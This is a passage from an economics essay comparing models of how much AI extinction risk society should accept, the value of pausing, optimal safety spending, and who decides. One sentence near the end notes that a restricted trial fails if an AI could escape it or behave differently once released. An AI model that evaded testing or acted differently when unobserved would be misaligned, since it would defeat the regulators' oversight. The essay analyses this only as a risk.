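If ordinary research and safer AI would halve mortality anyway, but 30 years later, the dangerous AI only brings that gain forward, and the cutoff drops from 25 percent to 11 percent. With a 50-year delay, it drops to 16 percent. The effect is even larger for a planner who discounts the future very little, whose cutoff falls from 91 percent to 22 percent with the same delay. In the fixed-births example, no risk would be acceptable, because the benefit would reach a limited number of generations while extinction would eliminate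 every later one.

The medical gains might also come slowly. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would reduce mortality quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then time to spread around the world. Trials could delay a superintelligence's treatments too. If mortality did not halve until 20 years after adoption, Jones's 25 percent would fall to 18 percent.

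Bostrom accepts that progress in medicine would strengthen the case for waiting. He says it might make sense to delay the launch for 50 years if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could change his answer more than many of the things he models in detail. Bostrom replied that longevity research has been slow so far but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as another reason to hold any pause as late as possible. His reply did not answer the objection, because it gave no probability.

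### Extinction and separate deaths

Jones concedes that many people reject his planner's equivalence between a 10 percent chance of extinction and the certain death of one person in ten. The two are equivalent in his main model because births are a fixed share of the population, so if a tenth of people die, the population is a tenth smaller forever. Real populations can recover. In his example with a fixed number of births, a disaster that killed a tenth of the living would take away only the rest of those people's lives, while a 10 percent chance of extinction puts every future generation at risk. A planner who counts future generations therefore has a reason to treat the extinction risk as worse, even without giving special weight to the end of humanity.

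People may also value humanity's survival for reasons that a sum of individual lives leaves out, such as the continuation of science, art or their own families. If the planner adds a penalty for extinction equal to the whole value of the future without AI, the 25 percent cutoff falls to 14 percent. A penalty ten times as large lowers it to 3 percent. Jones's calibration doesn't indicate how large the penalty should be.

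A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* used this equivalence to object to Bostrom's 97 percent. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom can mean the expected share of people who die. On that reading, under his simplest model, it would also be better to kill 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. The commenter argued that most people would find this monstrous, and that the gamble on extinction is even worse because extinction would leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat killing people differently from allowing technology to progress, and that a lottery with a few survivors would leave people with very unequal lives.

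Even modest concern for future generations changes his timing results. The same commenter reran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for their descendants' sake. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the wait before launch grows from 8 months to 11 years. The risk by then falls from about 19 percent to 6 percent, and people can still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

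Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where the discussion took place, called indifference to future people "deeply sociopathic". He argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments behave more as if they care about their present citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka agreed, but said that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends. Bostrom's point is about how governments spend money, and it doesn't show that people would accept extinction in return for living longer themselves.

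In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts people's wellbeing but mostly ignores their preferences. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He also accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, promoting a bold claim but retreating to a modest one when challenged. He argues that readers will conclude that the world should hurry, while Bostrom can say he only worked out what one moral view implies.

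The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar complaint on the forum. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this moral view as a whole and was studying one part of a complicated question at a time. He also conceded that people might well quote the paper in the way Kulveit feared.

Häggström also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Surgeons ask their patients before a risky operation, and Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replied to Kulveit that one can study how a decision would affect people's interests without settling who should make it.

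## Delay, safety spending and who decides

In "The AI Dilemma", society either uses a given AI or does without it. People mostly argue about whether to go more slowly or make AI safer first, but Jones's two models include neither option. He acknowledges this gap in his 2025 paper on safety spending. There he assumes that companies will develop AI and asks the "complementary question" of how much to spend on reducing the danger.

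### What a pause is worth

Jones's second model can be used to calculate how much a delay must reduce extinction risk to be worthwhile. Suppose AI carries a one-time extinction risk of 1 percent and society can wait a year before adopting it. With γ = 2, and if AI only makes people richer, waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.2 percentage points. If AI also halves the death rate, people die during the wait whom AI would have saved, so the risk has to fall by about 0.6 points, or more than half. But if the risk starts at 10 percent, a fall of about 0.5 points, or a twentieth of the risk, is enough. Delay is therefore easiest to justify when the risk is large, because even slow progress on safety then lowers it by more percentage points.

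Houlden studies a six-month pause when the risk is yearly, as in Jones's first model. He assumes that the economy grows at 30 percent with AI and 2 percent without it, and that AI brings a 1 percent yearly risk, which the pause cuts to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. Depending on γ and the discount rate, the pause changes the discounted value of the future by between about −0.4 and +3.27 percent. He finds gains only when γ is low and either the discount rate is also low or the pause achieves the larger cut.

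The losses at higher γ are hard to reproduce. With γ = 2, a 2 percent discount rate and the larger cut, Houlden's stated assumptions seem to imply a gain of about 0.2 percent. The planner runs AI for two or three years, so the cut avoids roughly a quarter of a percentage point of extinction risk, and people already close to the limit on utility lose less than that from half a year's delay. Houlden also let the planner choose the length of the pause, but that code had an error. In his corrected version, from August 2025, the planner chooses to pause in more cases than he first reported.

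Houlden doubts that a pause would make AI much safer unless people also invested in safety research. Nobody has measured how productive that research is, but *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) shows how much its productivity matters. Gan models a lab that divides its computing power between customers, stronger models and safety research. At full speed, the lab takes 18 months to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, and the chance that humans irreversibly lose control is 75 percent. The 75 percent is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and it covers more than extinction.

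A regulator wants to keep the risk near 1 percent a month and to stop a rival from taking the lead, which limits the delay to 12 months. To meet the risk goal, safety research has to cut the danger of the final model by a factor of about 57. At the productivity Gan assumes, this takes at least 17 of the 30 available months of the lab's entire computing power. If productivity is less than 0.57 times that level, no schedule can meet both goals. If it is somewhat above this minimum, the lab can do safety research first and then follow its original development schedule, reaching every stage the same number of months late. By then the lab has more chips, so development needs a smaller share of them and the lab can use the rest for more safety research. The total risk falls to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

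### Waiting to learn

Delay can be useful even if nobody makes AI safer, because people may find out how dangerous it is. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that can move each sector of its economy from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely it is that one will come. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is harmful and, if it is, a 10 percent chance each year that the harm appears. After 10 years without harm, the chance that the technology is harmful falls to about 8 percent, and after 20 years to about 3 percent.

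In this model, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage, and to speed up once a disaster looks unlikely. The planner is risk-neutral, so the caution comes from the chance that the harm will be permanent and doesn't depend on γ.

If a technology's possible damage is large and grows with its power, faster growth eventually becomes a reason to adopt it more slowly. This is because a faster-growing technology can do more harm, and a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. In Jones's models, by contrast, faster growth always makes AI more attractive.

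The argument applies less well to extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same rate however little they use the technology. That is plausible for two of their examples, disinformation and damage to schooling. But if the danger comes only from a much more capable future system, uneventful years with weaker systems provide little evidence about it, and nobody would be left to learn from the disaster itself.

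### Whether delay could prolong the danger

Jones's first model assumes that the danger ends when society switches AI off. Aschenbrenner (2020) suggests that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", in which it has the technology to destroy itself but is not yet rich enough to spend what safety requires. If so, stopping growth at that stage would leave humanity in danger.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) develop the idea by giving each level of technology its own yearly risk, which lasts as long as society stays at that level. Suppose safer technology is 50 years away and the risk until then is 1 percent a year, for a total risk of 39 percent. If society moves twice as fast, it gets there in 25 years and the total falls to 22 percent. If it stops halfway, the yearly risk never ends and catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

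Growth also makes people willing to pay more for safety, for the same reason that v(c) rises with income in Jones's models. The yearly risk may therefore first rise and then fall, as economists have argued that pollution does. The philosopher David Thorstad objected to the 2020 model because it makes consumption the source of the danger. According to a forum *Summary* of his paper, he thinks the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology itself, in which case the model gives little reason to expect them to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the 2024 version answers him, because in it the yearly risk rises with technology unless society gives up consumption to reduce it.

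They acknowledge that acceleration helps only if the world is already on course to become safer, and that the basic result requires everything that affects the risk to speed up together. The second condition is a serious problem for applying the argument to AI. In one of their examples, the chance of long-run survival falls from positive to zero when the dangerous technology accelerates but protective measures improve at a fixed pace. A company that builds stronger models faster than anyone learns to control them is in a similar position.

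Some dangers also come from inventing a technology rather than from living with it. If each new technology carries a one-time chance of catastrophe, inventing the same technologies faster doesn't change the total risk, and only stopping lowers it. The extinction risk in Jones's second model is of this kind. In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". That is a good reason not to treat stagnation as safe, but it doesn't show that AI development in particular should go faster.

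### How much to spend on safety

Jones starts his spending paper with a comparison to Covid-19. The United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of people. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that large, so similar spending might be worthwhile. Jones doesn't put much weight on the comparison, because the pandemic was short and 4 percent may not have been the right amount.

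His main argument uses the value of life. Spread over 20 years, the $100,000 that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth to each person comes to $5,000 a year, or nearly 6 percent of GDP. The calculation assumes that the money removes the whole risk, so Jones builds a model in which it removes only part. People spend x on safety in each year of a ten-year period, and at the end of it everyone dies with probability

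δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx).

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ (phi) is the share of that risk that unlimited spending could remove, N is the number of people paying, and α (alpha) measures how effective the spending is. Jones sets α using ξ (xi), the share of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent an entire year's GDP on safety. In his baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent, φ and ξ are one half, γ is 2, and future generations get no weight. The best plan is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

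Since these values are mostly guesses, Jones also runs 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. Safety spending of at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in 65 percent of them, and the best amount averages 8.1 percent of GDP across all of them. In a third of them the best amount is zero. If he gives future generations as much total weight as one population the size of today's, the share of simulations that justify spending at least 1 percent rises from 65 to 84 percent.

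The two papers are compatible, even though a planner would accept risks in the first that justify heavy spending to reduce them in the second. In the first paper, a planner with γ = 2 accepts a 1 percent risk because it is below the 4.9 percent cutoff, but the same planner would still pay to reduce it. Safety spending can also make an unacceptable AI acceptable. If safety work halved a 6 percent risk, the remaining 3 percent would be below the cutoff, although the planner would also have to count the cost of the work.

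Jones's 2025 paper puts consumption at $56,000 per person, up from about $40,000 in the first paper, but keeps the value of life at $10 million. A year of life is then worth about 4.5 times annual consumption rather than 6, which would raise the first paper's cutoff for γ = 2 from 4.9 percent to just over 6 percent.

### How well the money works

Optimal spending in the model drops to zero quite suddenly. If spending a year's GDP would remove 20 percent of the removable risk instead of half, the best plan is still to spend 7.2 percent of GDP a year, but if it would remove less than about 15 percent, the best plan is to spend nothing. Optimal spending also falls to zero if less than about 12 percent of the risk is removable at all, or if the initial risk is below about 0.24 percent. The share of simulations that favour spending, 65 percent, therefore depends heavily on the ranges Jones chose,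 which assume that on average half the risk is removable.

The formula may also underestimate how much small budgets reduce risk. It assumes that each dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining removable risk, so the first billion dollars reduces risk only slightly more than the thousandth billion. If a few cheap research projects could eliminate much of the removable risk, some spending would be worthwhile even when the model's optimal amount is zero.

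But money can also be wasted or do harm. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* (orders of magnitude) points out that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse. In the formula, spending can never raise the risk.

Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a planner with log utility, a 3 percent discount rate and 30 percent growth would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to eliminate a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. Consumption grows so fast in that world that after seven years the remaining 12.5 percent would equal what people consume today. The sacrifice is still enormous, even though log utility is the assumption under which people in Jones's models are most willing to accept extinction risk.

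They also find that a planner would accept a one-time risk of only 0.28 percent with γ = 1.5, or about 0.001 percent with γ = 2. Both figures are far below Jones's cutoffs, mainly because Growiec and Prettner set the zero point of utility at subsistence, which their results imply is about 1/47,000 of what people consume today, as though a person could survive on roughly a dollar a year. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth more than 400 times a year's consumption. If it were worth 6 times, as in Jones's calibration, the 0.28 percent would rise to about 16 percent, while the 87.5 percent would fall only to about 80 percent. Their case for spending on safety is therefore stronger than their case for refusing almost any risk.

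### Whose risk tolerance counts

All these planners apply one utility function to everyone, but the benefit people get from growth depends on their income. According to SIEPR, Jones thinks poorer countries might tolerate more risk from AI, because the same gain in income matters more to people who have little. In his first model, with 10 percent growth, a 2 percent yearly extinction risk and γ = 2, people with average American incomes would never switch AI on. For them, a year of life is worth 6 times their annual consumption. For people who consume half as much, it is worth only 2.5 times their own annual consumption, so they would run AI for about five years and accept a total extinction risk of 10 percent.

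This assumes that the poor share in the growth. If most of the income from AI went to shareholders in rich countries, poor people would gain little but face the same risk of extinction. They also have little say in whether to take that risk, since the leading AI companies are in the United States and China.

Jones also worries that the entrepreneurs who build AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person. A developer with near-log utility would accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 35 percent for 10 percent growth, while a public with γ = 2 would accept no more than 4.9 percent. Wealth alone doesn't explain the difference. If founders had the same γ = 2 as everyone else, their wealth would make them more cautious, since extra consumption would add almost nothing to their lives. To accept more risk than the public, they would have to be unusually tolerant of risk or want something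 other than consumption, such as power or a place in history. Growiec and Prettner suspect that the political leaders and chief executives who make the decision will have exceptionally low aversion to existential risk, judging by their public appearances and careers.

Competition can push even cautious people to release a dangerous AI. Suppose a company thinks its AI has a 9 percent chance of killing everyone, and expects that if it holds back, a rival will release one with a 10 percent chance. Releasing its own AI first then looks safer, even if everyone at both companies would prefer that neither AI existed.

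Safety spending has a similar problem, because each government would be tempted to leave the cost to others. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, finds Jones's case for spending "incontrovertible" but notes that he doesn't specify who would pay. Chevalier suggests that national governments could pay in proportion to their economies. If Jones's baseline describes the whole world, and people everywhere value their lives at the same multiple of consumption, the world should spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety. On the same assumptions, a country that had to act alone and counted only its own citizens would spend nothing if it produced less than about 24 percent of world output.

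Economists usually propose taxes for harms that companies impose on others. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms that bear only part of the damage adopt the new technology too quickly, and a tax set separately for each sector can correct this. If regulators can't tailor the tax, they can ban the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) argue that taxes fall short when developers and regulators disagree about the danger and regulators can't observe what developers believe. They propose that the regulator decide whether an AI needs a restricted trial, then use the results to decide whether to allow its release. But a trial is of little use if the system could escape from it or behave differently once released.

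National regulators also have to worry about rivals abroad. In one model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader that is six months ahead can pause alone for about 12 months before its rival overtakes it. A longer pause would need the agreement of the rival, which may have a different income, tolerance for risk and estimate of the danger.
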